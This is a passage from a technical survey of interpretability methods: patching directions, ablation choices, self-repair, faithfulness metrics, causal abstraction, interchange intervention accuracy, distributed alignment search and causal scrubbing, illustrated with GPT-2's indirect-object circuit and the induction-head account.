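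A component can pass a sufficiency test and still depend on other components. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron combines the two words. Restoring only the neuron's saved value recovers the answer because that value already includes the information the head copied, so the test doesn't show that the neuron can do the job without the head.

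Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show that the two directions differ by an interaction term:

drop from corrupting = rise from restoring + interaction

The interaction measures how much a component's effect depends on the rest of the model. In the toy circuits, it is 0 − 1 = −1 where either head suffices and 1 − 0 = +1 where both are needed. GPT-2 small also has large interactions. Restoring name mover 9.9 (layer 9, head 9) raised the logit difference by 2.575, more than any other head, but corrupting it lowered the difference by only 0.294, so the interaction was −2.281. The nine duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads show the opposite pattern. All nine rank among the top 26 heads by corruption effect, but only one does by restoration effect.

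When the corrupted prompts used three unrelated names, the rankings of all heads from the two directions had a correlation of 0.509 in GPT-2 small and 0.15 in the larger GPT-2 medium. The correlation in GPT-2 small rose to 0.919 when the corrupted prompts only swapped the two names. The interaction tends to be small when the prompts are similar, but similar prompts can also make the rankings miss some heads. With the swapped names, none of the circuit's four induction heads is in the top 26 when heads are ranked by corrupting patches.

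The sign of the interaction doesn't show which other components are involved. Four of the backup heads behave much like name movers and have negative interactions, which suggests that they are redundant with the name movers. But when Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated the name movers, three of the four had about the same effect as before.

### Path patching and steering

An ordinary patch affects everything downstream, so it can't show whether a head acts on the output directly or through another head. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to distinguish these cases. They ran the model on the clean prompt but passed a head's value from the corrupted prompt only to the chosen receivers.

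They began with the output as the receiver. They identified heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 as name movers because patching them sharply lowered the logit difference, and 10.7 and 11.10 as negative name movers because patching them raised it. They then made the receiver the name movers' queries, the vectors that determine where those heads attend. Four earlier heads, the S-inhibition heads, had a large effect by this route, and patching all four shifted the name movers' attention towards "John". Each result supports a claim about one connection, and the researchers linked these claims to explain the circuit.

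Steering adds αv to an activation h, which shifts h along the direction v while keeping what the prompt put there. If the output changes as expected, the shift is sufficient to change the behaviour, but the model may not rely on v in ordinary runs, for the reasons Venkatesh and Kurapath gave.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put steering, patching and ablation on one scale. They study how models judge statements true or false, using pairs of statements that differ in one fact. Suppose a neuron has the value 5 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner. When the model reads the true statement, the dose for any inserted value a is

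λ = (a − 3) / 2

where 3 is the midpoint of the two values and 2 is half the distance between them. The normal value gives a dose of +1, the midpoint gives 0, and a swap with the partner gives −1. Strong steering goes beyond −1.

Zero ablation gives −1.5 in this example, which pushes the neuron's signal further towards "false" than a real false statement would, rather than removing it. On the false statement, the same ablation strengthens the correct signal. Mean ablation gives a value near 0 on average, but not for every pair. Two studies that both report "ablating" a neuron may therefore have changed its signal by quite different amounts.

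### Self-repair

When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers together, the logit difference fell by only 5%. They repeated the path patching in the damaged model and classified the eight heads that now had the largest direct effect on the output as backup name movers. Later components often compensate for part of the damage from an ablation, which researchers call self-repair.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the backups are responsible for the repair. Removing the name movers lowered the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backups' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When the researchers also froze the backups at their outputs from the intact run, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57, so the backups' response accounts for part of the repair.

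Gong and colleagues also propose finding backups by ablating each head twice, once in the intact model and once with the name movers removed, and ranking heads by how much the effect grows. This method ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. The evidence from other mechanisms is weaker. The ranking agreed with measured repair in 11 of 12 further tests, but the average agreement was only 0.12, where 1 would be perfect.

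Gong and colleagues describe backups as dormant until something fails. Ahmad and colleagues argue that nothing switches on. In their account, a later component's contribution to the answer is a straight line in the dose applied to the earlier one:

E(λ) = own + γλ

If the slope γ is negative, the later component's contribution rises steadily as the earlier signal weakens, and ablation only reveals an existing relationship. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the results at intermediate doses fairly well (R² between 0.65 and 0.91 across four models). Of 81 later components, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were negative. In GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit, seven of the ten testable heads followed the same rule, all with negative slopes.

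The two accounts are closer than they sound. Gong and colleagues' backups already contributed 0.57 in the intact model, and their response grew as more name movers were missing, so it looks gradual rather than all-or-nothing. But Ahmad and colleagues mainly studied one true-or-false task, and a fixed link between two components may not be the whole explanation. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) describes removing ten retrieval heads from Pythia-410M, one at a time. Backup heads contributed more at each stage, while heads that normally suppress copied tokens almost stopped doing so. Cutting only the retrieval heads' direct input to the backups didn't reproduce the backup response, so at least some of it depends on indirect routes.

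Self-repair means that a small ablation effect is poor evidence that a component does little. Ablation measures how well the model performs without the component after later components have adjusted. To measure what the component contributes in an ordinary run, a researcher has to freeze those later components or use path patching.

### How much the choice of ablation matters

Researchers judge a whole circuit by its faithfulness, the share of the model's performance that remains when they ablate everything outside the circuit. Wang and colleagues' circuit scored 3.10, compared with 3.56 for the full model, so its faithfulness was 87%.

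In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) reran this test with small changes, such as ablating connections instead of whole heads, resampling instead of averaging, or ablating at every token position. Some versions gave scores above 100% and others below 0%. The version closest to Wang and colleagues' description of the circuit, which specifies both connections and positions, had a median well over 100%. Scores also varied widely between prompts, so the average can be good even when many individual prompts match poorly.

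Miller and colleagues traced one cause of disagreement between ablation methods in a tiny transformer built to run a known program. One connection carried only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input, so resample ablation had no effect, while zero ablation broke the program. The connection belongs in the circuit only if working out positions is part of the task, so the choice of ablation helps define the quantity being estimated. Likewise, zero ablation is appropriate if an account of the indirect-object task should explain why the model outputs a name at all, and mean ablation if it should explain only the choice between names.

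Vaidyanathan and colleagues' work on interactions helps explain why scores for whole circuits are so odd. Using resampled values, they found that ablating the circuit's 26 heads lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads in the model lowered it by only 3.68. The heads outside the circuit help when the circuit is intact, but push the model towards the wrong name when the circuit is ablated.

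This causes trouble for a common scoring rule. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) defines faithfulness in the same form as the recovery score:

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(model) − m(nothing))

where m is performance with only the named part left unablated. Completeness applies the same formula to everything outside the circuit. A perfect circuit scores 1 on faithfulness and 0 on completeness. In Vaidyanathan and colleagues' experiment, ablating the heads outside the circuit cost 1.44. Applied to attention heads alone, the formula gives a faithfulness of (3.68 − 1.44) / 3.68 = 0.61 and a completeness of (3.68 − 4.75) / 3.68 = −0.29.

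A circuit can also score high on faithfulness while missing parts. Wang and colleagues found that a smaller circuit, without the backups or negative name movers, was about as faithful as the full one. So they removed the same heads from the circuit and the model and checked whether the two still behaved alike. The two did for most sets of heads, but a deliberate search found sets that left a gap of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference.

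Mean ablation is still common, partly because stricter tests are hard to pass. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) uses it but acknowledges that it may put a model into unnatural states. In early trials, one condition of causal scrubbing, which resamples everything irrelevant under a hypothesis, was much harder to satisfy.

Some findings don't depend on the ablation method. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) examines a model that has seen examples of addition in which every answer is one too high. Ablating a set of heads made the model return to ordinary sums, whether the ablation replaced the heads' outputs with zero, a mean or a value chosen for each prompt.

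### Controls for a claim about a component

Damaging any part of a network may change its output, so a claim about particular components needs a comparison with others. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared each of 75 circuits with 100 random sets of connections of the same size, and every circuit outperformed all 100. This test is easy to pass, because a random set of connections is unlikely to contain a working path from input to output.

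For a harder comparison, Gong and colleagues drew 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task and overall change to the output. Removing these sets did not expose the known backups. The ranking placed a backup above another head only 40% of the time, slightly worse than chance, compared with about 94% when they removed the name movers. The backups' response therefore depends on which heads are missing, not just on how badly the model is damaged.

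A researcher should also repeat the test on the same components with several types of ablation. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) does this with removal and both directions of patching, and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) repeats its main zero-ablation experiments with mean ablation. If the results disagree, the finding isn't necessarily false. When zero ablation does damage but mean ablation doesn't, the model may need only the component's constant output. When the two directions of patching disagree, the component probably interacts with others. In either case, the claim has to state which intervention was used.

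The last control measures the effect on unrelated behaviour. Gong and colleagues compared their eight selected heads with eight rivals chosen only for having large effects once the name movers were removed. Adding the rival heads to the circuit brought its response to losing the name movers closer to the full model's, with a gap of 0.18 against 0.24 for the selected heads. Judged by that gap alone, the rivals would have looked like the better explanation. But ablating them along with the name movers changed the model's predictions on unrelated text more than three times as much (a KL divergence, or difference between two sets of probabilities, of 0.47 against 0.14). The rivals also did worse in a second test on the indirect-object task. With the name movers removed, freezing the rival heads at their intact outputs lowered the logit difference by only 0.03, against 0.90 for the selected heads.

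## What does causal abstraction require of an explanation?

Ablation and patching can show that a component matters, but not what information it carries. Name mover head 9.9, for example, has a large effect on the indirect-object task, but it could carry the name "Mary", the position of that name in the sentence, or a general signal that other heads need.

An explanation has to state which variable a component carries and what the rest of the network does with it. In causal abstraction, researchers test the whole explanation by writing it as a small causal model, making matching changes to that model and to the network, and checking whether the results agree. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) set out the theory in *Causal Abstraction* to rule out "just-so" stories, explanations that sound right but have no connection to what happens inside the network.

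### The definition

A causal model consists of variables and rules for computing each variable from the others. A neural network fits this description, with activations as the variables and rules that come from its weights. Researchers call the network the low-level model and the proposed explanation the high-level model. The definition has four parts:

1. The high-level model H has a few variables that people can interpret, such as "the sum of the first two numbers", and rules that connect them.
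2. The alignment pairs each variable X in H with a site in the network, which is a set of activations. It also includes a function π that translates the site's values into values of X. The alignment ignores activations that have no counterpart in H.
3. The intervention map ω turns a change to the network into a change to H. For example, "set this site to a" becomes "set X to π(a)".
4. Intervening on the network and then translating the result must give the same answer as translating the intervention and then carrying it out on H.

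In symbols, the fourth part is

τ(N_i) = H_ω(i)

where N_i stands for all the values in the network under intervention i, τ translates them into H's variables, and H_ω(i) stands for all the values in H under the matching intervention. The equation must hold for every intervention that has a counterpart in H. Choosing an input counts as an intervention, so H also has to match the network on ordinary runs.

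An older problem in medicine shows why the intervention map matters. Zhang (2024), in *Causal Abstraction in Model Interpretability*, recounts that in experiments, raising total cholesterol seemed both to increase and to decrease the risk of heart disease. Total cholesterol combines two types, LDL and HDL, which affect the heart differently. Raising it is therefore not one definite change to the body, so a model with only that variable can't predict the result. A variable in a high-level model of a network has the same defect if two activations both count as X = 1 but affect the output differently.

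Causal abstraction requires a mapping under which a physical system's states follow a computation's steps, even when someone intervenes on the system. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe an early philosophical account of computation in which the mapping did not have to hold under interventions. Critics argued that this condition was so weak that it made claims about what a system computes trivial. Causal abstraction is stricter, but a very flexible mapping can still make its test too easy, as a later section explains.

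### Adding three numbers

A post by the Stanford AI Lab introduces the method with a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z, and always gets the right answer. The hypothesis is that it first adds x and y, stores z separately, and then adds the two results:

S = x + y, w = z, output = S + w

To work the example in full, suppose the network has three hidden sites with these values (the weights are invented, and the researcher doesn't know them):

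h₁ = z, h₂ = x + y, h₃ = x + y, output = h₁ + 0·h₂ + h₃

The researcher thinks that h₃ carries S and tests this with two inputs, a base and a source.

1. On the base input (1, 3, 5), H gives S = 4, w = 5 and an output of 9.
2. On the source input (4, 5, 6), H gives S = 9, w = 6 and an output of 15.
3. The researcher runs H on the base again but sets S to 9, its value on the source. H now gives 9 + 5 = 14.
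4. The researcher runs the network on the base and overwrites h₃ with its value on the source. The network also gives 5 + 9 = 14.

This is an interchange intervention. It copies activations as activation patching does, but here the hypothesis predicts a specific output, 14, which is not the right answer for either input. Copying at a site that carries other information would usually give a different output.

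| What the site carries | Output after the swap |
|---|---|
| Nothing the network uses | 9 |
| z | 10 |
| y | 11 |
| x | 12 |
| y + z | 12 |
| x + z | 13 |
| x + y | 14 |
| x + y + z | 15 |

One pair of inputs doesn't distinguish between all the rival explanations. A site that carries x and one that carries y + z would both give 12. With (5, 5, 6) as the source instead, the first would give 13 and the second 12.

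The site h₂ also contains x + y, so a probe could read the sum from it perfectly. But the network multiplies h₂ by zero, so copying h₂ from the source into the base leaves the output at 9 instead of raising it to 14. The Stanford researchers use probes only to choose promising sites, and test them with swaps.

The choice of pairs matters too. If the source is (2, 2, 9), then S is 4 on both inputs, and the hypothesis predicts that the output will stay at 9. Swapping h₃ gives 9, but so does swapping the unused site h₂, so the pair provides no evidence that a site carries x + y. It can only rule out a site that carries something else, such as the full sum, which would give 13. If x and y are random digits from 0 to 9, then 6.7% of pairs have equal values of x + y, and h₂ would pass that share of the tests. For a yes-or-no variable that is true half the time, an unused site would pass at least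 half of the tests.

Copying values from real runs limits the test to values that actually arise in the model, which *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) suggests may be more natural for neural networks. It also means the researcher doesn't have to write down the translation π. Whatever value h₃ has on (4, 5, 6) counts as S = 9, because H gives S = 9 on that input. If two inputs produced the same value of h₃ but different values of S, no consistent translation would exist and the hypothesis would be false.

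### Interchange intervention accuracy

Real networks rarely pass every test, so researchers report the share of swaps for which the network and H agree. This is the interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA:

IIA = (1/|P|) · Σ over (b, s) in P of 1[ N_{site←site(s)}(b) = H_{X←X(s)}(b) ]

P is the set of tested input pairs, each with a base b and a source s. N_{site←site(s)}(b) is the network's output on b when the site is set to the value it takes on s, and H_{X←X(s)}(b) is the high-level model's output on b when X is set to the value it takes on s. The bracket equals 1 if the two outputs agree and 0 otherwise.

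If the base and source are always the same input, the swap changes nothing and IIA is just the network's ordinary accuracy relative to H. With different inputs, a network can have perfect accuracy and a low IIA. Suppose a network finds the larger of two numbers by computing

½(x + y + |x − y|)

and gets |x − y| by adding two neurons, one equal to x − y when x is larger and the other equal to y − x when y is larger. Each neuron is otherwise zero. A researcher might propose that these neurons carry a yes-or-no answer to "is x larger?" and that the network then outputs the larger number. This describes its behaviour correctly on every input. But if the researcher copies both neurons from (10, 7) into a run on (5, 7), the hypothesis predicts 5, and the network gives ½(5 + 7 + 3) = 7.5. The neurons carry the size of the gap as well as its direction.

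IIA is also weaker than the full definition, which requires every variable in H to match. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) points out that IIA uses only the high-level model's output, not its variables, mechanisms or causal graph. A perfect score can therefore support a claim about one site's role without confirming every step of the explanation.

### What a score below 100% means

An IIA of 78% means that the hypothesis predicted the wrong output for 22% of the pairs tested. The score doesn't show whether the failures are scattered or the hypothesis is right for some inputs and wrong for others. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) separates these cases by finding groups of inputs within which almost every pair can be swapped successfully.

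They fine-tuned GPT-2 small to compute a logical formula, (A and B) or C, where each of the three conditions was true half the time. They looked for a site that carried the final answer and found one with an IIA of about 0.78. "A and B" was false in one large group of inputs where swaps worked. The answer for these inputs is C, so a site that carries only C looks like it carries the answer.

Arithmetic supports this reading. If the three conditions are independent and the site carries exactly C, a swap agrees with the hypothesis whenever C is true on the source, which is half the time. When C is false, the swap agrees only if "A and B" has the same value on both inputs, which has probability (¼)² + (¾)² = 0.625. The expected IIA is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.625 = 0.81, close to the observed score. A site the network didn't use would score 0.53. The site carries a different variable that often agrees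 with the right answer, so it would be a mistake to read 0.78 as "78% of the way to the right answer".

In a second experiment, Li and colleagues gave Gemma-2-2B-Instruct prompts that listed ten groups of items, such as "John fills a cup with beer", then asked a question such as "Who filled a cup?". They hypothesized that the model finds the answer by the group's position in the list. Only 24% of prompt pairs passed swaps in both directions. When the researchers kept only questions about the first three groups and the last one, interchange intervention accuracy rose to 90%. The hypothesis describes the ends of the list fairly well but fails in the middle, a difference the overall average doesn't show.

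High scores within a group can be misleading, however. In Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers tested a subspace that was supposed to carry the language spoken in a city. Its IIA on new data was only 14.3%, but it was about 98% among English-speaking cities and among Spanish-speaking cities. If two cities share a language, the hypothesis predicts that swapping the subspace will change nothing, so a subspace with no effect would score just as well. Swaps between cities with different languages are a better test of whether the subspace carries language, and most of those failed.

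### Finding a subspace that carries the variable

So far each site has been a set of neurons. A network may instead spread a variable over many neurons that also carry other variables. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with a network that takes two inputs, p and q, each 0 or 1, and determines whether both are 1. It has two neurons:

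h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q

h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q

The network outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ is more than 1.8, which happens only for (1, 1), where the total is 1.88. If h₁ carries p and h₂ carries q, then copying h₁ from (1, 1) into a run on (0, 1) should change p to 1 and make the output "true". But the total is 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the network outputs "false".

The hypothesis that the network stores p and q separately is still right, and the only mistake was choosing single neurons as the sites. The two neurons are p and q rotated by 20 degrees, so rotating them back gives two coordinates equal to p and q. If the researcher swaps the first coordinate and then converts the result back to neuron activations, the total is 1.88 and the answer is "true".

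Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for such a rotation automatically. For each base and source, it replaces the base activation h_b with

h_new = h_b + P(h_s − h_b)

where h_s is the source activation and P projects onto a chosen number of the rotated coordinates. This swaps the subspace and leaves everything perpendicular to it unchanged. DAS then compares the network's output with the output that H gives after the matching swap, and adjusts the rotation by gradient descent to bring them closer. The network's weights stay fixed. The original method requires the researcher to try different subspace sizes, and Boundless DAS, from *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), learns the size as well.

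The main experiment used a small network that takes four objects, w, x, y and z, as input and outputs "true" if w = x and y = z are both true or both false. One hypothesis is that the network first computes whether w = x and whether y = z, and then compares the two results. The table gives the highest IIA in the network's first layer; chance is about 0.50.

| Variables in the high-level model | DAS | Search over groups of neurons |
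|---|---|---|
| Whether w = x and whether y = z | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Only whether w = x | 0.99 | 0.64 |
| The identity of w | 0.52 | 0.50 |

A researcher limited to groups of neurons would probably have rejected the correct hypothesis. The low score for the identity of w shows that DAS couldn't make every hypothesis fit this network. The scores are somewhat optimistic, since they are the best of three attempts and come from the same data used to learn the rotation. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) instead evaluates learned rotations on interventions held out from training. Even with held-out interventions, a flexible enough search can find alignments that don't reflect how the network works, as a later section explains.

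A subspace can also get a perfect score without storing the variable it seems to store. Geiger, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to decide whether one sentence implies another when they differ in a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". Using DAS, they found a subspace that seemed to store the relation between the two words ("a taxi is a car"), with an IIA of 1.00. They then found a smaller subspace inside it that stored the identity of the first word, with an IIA of up to 0.98. They concluded that the larger subspace stored the two words and not the relation between them. The same test on the equality network scored only 0.51, so that network does seem to store whether w = x without storing w itself in that subspace.

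The addition example has the same ambiguity. Swapping a site that stores x and y separately, for the network to add later, also gives 14. To distinguish this site from one that stores only their sum, the researcher has to look for a part that carries x alone. Swapping that part would give 4 + 3 + 5 = 12.

### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) tests an explanation by replacing as many activations as the explanation allows without changing any value in the high-level model. If the explanation is right, the network should perform as well as before.

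For the addition network, suppose the hypothesis is that h₃ carries x + y, h₁ carries z and h₂ is irrelevant. For the input (1, 3, 5), the algorithm works as follows:

1. For h₃, it picks a random input with the same x + y, say (2, 2, 9), and uses the value of h₃ on that input, which is 4.
2. For h₁, it picks a random input with the same z, say (7, 0, 5), and uses the value 5.
3. For h₂, it picks any input at all, say (6, 1, 3), and uses the value 7.
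4. It computes the output from these three values: 5 + 0·7 + 4 = 9.

The output is still right even though the three values come from different inputs. The algorithm repeats this for many inputs and compares the average performance with that of the intact network.

Suppose the hypothesis is that h₂ carries x + y and h₃ is irrelevant. The algorithm may then take h₃ from any input. If it uses (6, 1, 3), h₃ becomes 7 and the output is 5 + 7 = 12, which shows that the hypothesis is wrong. Because scrubbing also randomises everything the hypothesis leaves out, it can detect the unused site without changing x + y in the high-level model.

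The procedure is recursive, and each further detail in a hypothesis allows more replacements. If the hypothesis also states that h₃ depends only on x and y, the algorithm recomputes h₃ instead of copying it from an intact run on (2, 2, 9). It takes x from one input where x is 2, y from another where y is 2, and z from a random input.

Redwood Research applied this method to a small transformer that determines whether a sequence of parentheses is balanced. The score was the share of performance recovered, where 100% is the intact model's loss and 0% is the loss with randomly shuffled labels. The basic hypothesis was that three heads pass the important information to the output. Two check that the sequence has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses and starts with an opening one, and the third checks that no parenthesis closes before it opens. With a detailed account of how the first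 two heads work, the hypothesis recovered 88%. With a detailed account of the third head instead, it recovered 84%, and with both, 72%.

A hypothesis that makes fewer claims allows fewer replacements, so it has fewer chances to fail. These figures therefore don't mean that the vaguer hypotheses were better. A score is informative only if we also know how much the hypothesis is meant to explain. The same method recovered much less for a simple account of induction heads, which the next section examines.

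### Why the two tests can disagree

| | Interchange interventions | Causal scrubbing |
|---|---|---|
| Variables in the high-level model | Change to their values on the source | Keep their values |
| Parts of the network outside the hypothesis | Compute as usual | Take values from random inputs |
| Expected result | The output that the high-level model gives | The same performance as before |
| How researchers score it | Agreement on each pair | Average performance over all inputs |

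In *A Comparison of Causal Scrubbing, Causal Abstractions, and Related Methods*, Jenner and colleagues (2023) examine interchange tests, causal scrubbing and a third method, locally consistent abstraction, which checks only the immediate effects of each step. They show that each method accepts some hypotheses that another rejects. They don't give a counterexample for every pair of methods, but the addition network provides a hypothesis that interchange tests accept and scrubbing rejects, and another for which the reverse is true.

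Suppose we hypothesize that h₁ and h₃ each carry the entire input, and that the network adds up the three numbers in each copy and averages the two totals. This gives the right answer on ordinary runs. Causal scrubbing may replace a site's value only with its value on an input that has the same x, y and z, so it changes nothing and the hypothesis passes. But the hypothesis fails an interchange test that copies h₃ from (4, 5, 6) into (1, 3, 5), because it predicts (9 + 15)/2 = 12 and the network outputs 14.

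Suppose a hypothesis includes only h₃, as the site for x + y. It passes every interchange test on h₃ because h₁, which it omits, still supplies z. Causal scrubbing treats h₁ as irrelevant and takes its value from a random input, so the sum comes out wrong. The hypothesis is correct about what h₃ carries but incomplete as an account of how the network adds, so whether this failure counts against it depends on its purpose.

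Jenner and colleagues identify two more differences. Scrubbing can give each path through the network its own input, which can create combinations of activations that ordinary swaps can't. It may therefore catch errors that those swaps miss. But scrubbing compares averages, so a hypothesis can pass if the replacements make the network worse on some inputs and better on others.

Both tests check only the final output, so they can accept a hypothesis that includes imaginary steps with no effect on that output. Checking the intermediate variables, as the full definition of causal abstraction requires, would expose these steps. Scrubbing also cannot distinguish two variables that always vary together in the data, so the choice of inputs matters as much for scrubbing as for a probe.

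Buck Shlegeris, who helped develop causal scrubbing, later commented on Redwood Research's post that he still considered the method the most reasonable measure of how much an explanation covers. But explanations scored poorly on it, which helped persuade his team to abandon interpretability research, and he doubted that anyone had very faithfully explained a model larger than a toy. Like Nanda and colleagues, he now prefers to judge methods by their success on practical tasks. A reply pointed out that explanations of small networks trained on modular arithmetic had held up well under the same kind of test, although such successes come mostly from very simple models.

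### Restating a head claim and a feature claim

"Head 9.9 is a name mover" and "this feature activates for harmful requests" both leave out parts of the definition, which the table fills in. The base for the head claim is the usual prompt about Mary and John, which names Mary first, and the base for the feature claim is a harmless request in plain words.

| | Name movers | Harm feature |
|---|---|---|
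| High-level model | Find the name that appears only once, then output it | Determine whether the request is harmful, then refuse if it is |
| Site | The combined output of the three name movers at the last token | The projection onto the feature's direction, at a stated layer and token |
| Source that changes the variable | "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Tom gave a drink to" | A harmful request |
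| Predicted output | "Alice" | A refusal |
| Source that keeps the variable the same | "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" | A harmless history question about bombings |
| Predicted output | "Mary" | An answer |
| Output if a rival explanation is right | "John", if the heads carry the name's position | A refusal, if the feature carries alarming words |

Both kinds of source are necessary. The first kind tests whether the network uses the variable, and an unused site would fail this test. The second kind can distinguish the proposed variable from a rival that is usually correlated with it, but can't detect an unused site.

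The claim about heads now covers all three name movers, because swapping only head 9.9 would leave the other two carrying "Mary", and the model might keep its answer even if the explanation were right. The prediction is also stricter than predicting a rise in the logit difference, because the model has to output "Alice", a name that isn't in the base prompt.

The feature claim needs a larger addition because "activates for harmful requests" includes no rule for what the network does next, so it doesn't predict the result of a swap. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* notes that researchers usually need a fully specified high-level model before they can begin this kind of test. Here the added rule is that the model refuses if the request is harmful. Under this rule, the reverse swap, which copies the feature's value from a harmless request into a harmful one, should make the model comply.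 If the model still refuses, the feature may be only one of several signals that can trigger a refusal, and the high-level model needs another variable.

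## Does the standard account of the induction circuit survive intervention?

An induction head continues a sequence that has already appeared in the text. For example, after "Dursley" has appeared once, it raises the probability of "ley" when "Durs" next appears. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues explained this as the combined effect of two attention heads in different layers, and their explanation is now standard. It specifies where each piece of information comes from, so researchers can test its steps separately. In the most detailed test, the simplest version of the explanation accounted for only about a third of what the induction heads contributed.

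### Queries, keys and values

At each position, an attention head computes three vectors: a query, a key and a value. Leaving out a scaling factor and a final matrix, the head's output at position i is

output_i = Σ_j a_ij v_j, with a_ij = softmax_j(q_i · k_j)

The dot product of the query q_i with each key k_j measures how well the two match, and the softmax turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The queries and keys therefore determine where the head attends, and the values determine what it passes on.

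Suppose the model splits "Dursley" into two tokens, "Durs" and "ley". The standard account has four steps:

1. At the first "ley", a previous-token head in an earlier layer attends to the token before it and adds a signal to the residual stream that means "the previous token was 'Durs'".
2. At the second "Durs", the induction head computes its query from the current token.
3. The induction head's key at "ley" comes from the signal that the previous-token head added there. This key matches the query, so the head attends from the second "Durs" to "ley".
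4. The induction head's value at "ley" carries the token "ley" itself. The head copies it to the output and raises its logit.

Without the first step, the second "Durs" could match only the first "Durs", and the head would copy the wrong token. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) reports that one-layer models have no induction heads for this reason.

According to the standard account, the induction head's queries depend only on the current token, its keys only on the previous-token head, and its values only on the token it attends to.

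### What attention patterns show

Olsson and colleagues could trace these steps through the weights of two-layer models without MLPs. Doing the same in large models was much harder, so they defined an induction head by its behaviour instead. When a random sequence of tokens repeats, an induction head attends to the token that followed the current one the first time and makes that token more likely. Because the tokens are random, the model can't be relying on knowledge of which words usually go together.

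Many researchers now use only the attention half of this definition. *What Survives the Reset* (2026), for example, labels a head an induction head if it puts more than 30% of its attention, on average, on the correct token. That score measures where the head attends, but not which earlier heads produced the match, what the head copies, or whether the output depends on it.

*Solution or Skeleton?* (2026) compares the same kind of score with the results of patching. In three code models, the completion depended on whether a neighbouring piece of code was finished or only a stub. Copying one head's output from the finished case into the stub case showed how much of that difference the head carried. Only one or two of the 12 most influential heads in each model were induction heads by the 30% rule, and the most influential head in each had an induction score of zero. Across all heads, the correlation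 between score and effect was at most 0.13. These results show that a high induction score is a poor guide to which heads carry information from the context. They don't refute the two-head account, because patching heads one at a time understated their joint effect in two of the models, and the task is broader than repeating a sequence.

### Scrubbing the two-head account

Redwood Research tested the account in 2022 with causal scrubbing, which replaces activations that are irrelevant under a hypothesis with activations from other inputs. The model had two layers of eight attention heads and no MLPs. The researchers used attention patterns to identify heads 1.5 and 1.6 as induction heads and head 0.0 as the previous-token head (layers and heads are numbered from zero). They measured the model's loss on web text immediately after tokens for which repetition tends to predict the next token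 better than general word-pair frequencies do. They didn't require induction to give the right answer in each case, because they also wanted to explain when the model relies on it.

The intact model's loss was 0.160. When the two induction heads received a different text while the rest of the model ran normally, the loss rose to 0.213. The hypotheses therefore compete to explain a difference of 0.053, and the score for each is the share of that difference it recovers:

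recovered = (0.213 − loss under the hypothesis) / 0.053

The researchers first tested the claims about the induction heads' three inputs one at a time. They let the values depend on the real text only through the token itself, and took the contribution of the first layer's heads from another text. This recovered 90%. The same restriction on the queries recovered only 51%. For the keys, they kept only what head 0.0 passes on from the previous token, which recovered 79%.

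With all three restrictions, the score was 35%, which corresponds to a loss of 0.213 − 0.35 × 0.053 ≈ 0.194. This is closer to the loss with the induction heads disrupted than to the loss of the intact model. The separate shortfalls of 49, 21 and 10 points add up to 80, more than the combined shortfall of 65, so the damage from the three restrictions partly overlaps.

The 35% result shows that the simple account is incomplete, although the previous-token head does supply most of what the keys need. The result didn't greatly surprise specialists. Some of the Olsson et al. team guessed roughly the right figures when the researchers described the experiment to them. Part of the shortfall may come from misleading information that resampling can insert.

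### Refining the hypothesis

The researchers then let more of the first layer's output reach the induction heads. The table shows how much of the 0.053 each version recovered.

| Version | Queries | Keys | Values | All together | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% | 0.194 |
| 1. Adds first-layer heads' usual effect on the current or previous token | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% | 0.180 |
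| 2. Also uses the last three tokens for queries and keys | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% | 0.173 |
| 3. Also leaves four first-layer heads unrestricted | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% | 0.165 |
| 4. Replaces version 3's exemption with a rule for three of those heads | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% | 0.167 |

Version 1 accounts for the many first-layer heads that attend partly to the current token. These heads add a transformed copy of the token to the residual stream, and the induction heads seem to have learned to use this copy along with the original. Version 1 includes the copy but computes it with attention patterns from another text. The induction heads can then use the average effect of the first-layer heads, but not changes in those heads' attention that depend on context.

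Version 2 allows longer matches. The model actually splits "Dursley" into three tokens, "D", "urs" and "ley". At the second "urs", both the current token and the one before it match the earlier occurrence, which is better evidence that "ley" will follow than a match on "urs" alone. Three tokens was the shortest span that captured nearly all of this effect.

Some error remained because heads 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 often attend to every earlier copy of the current token. At the word "Democratic", for instance, head 0.2 spreads its attention over all previous uses of "Democratic". An attention pattern taken from another text misses those copies. Version 3 avoids this by letting these three heads and the previous-token head run normally on the real text, and it has the best score in the table.

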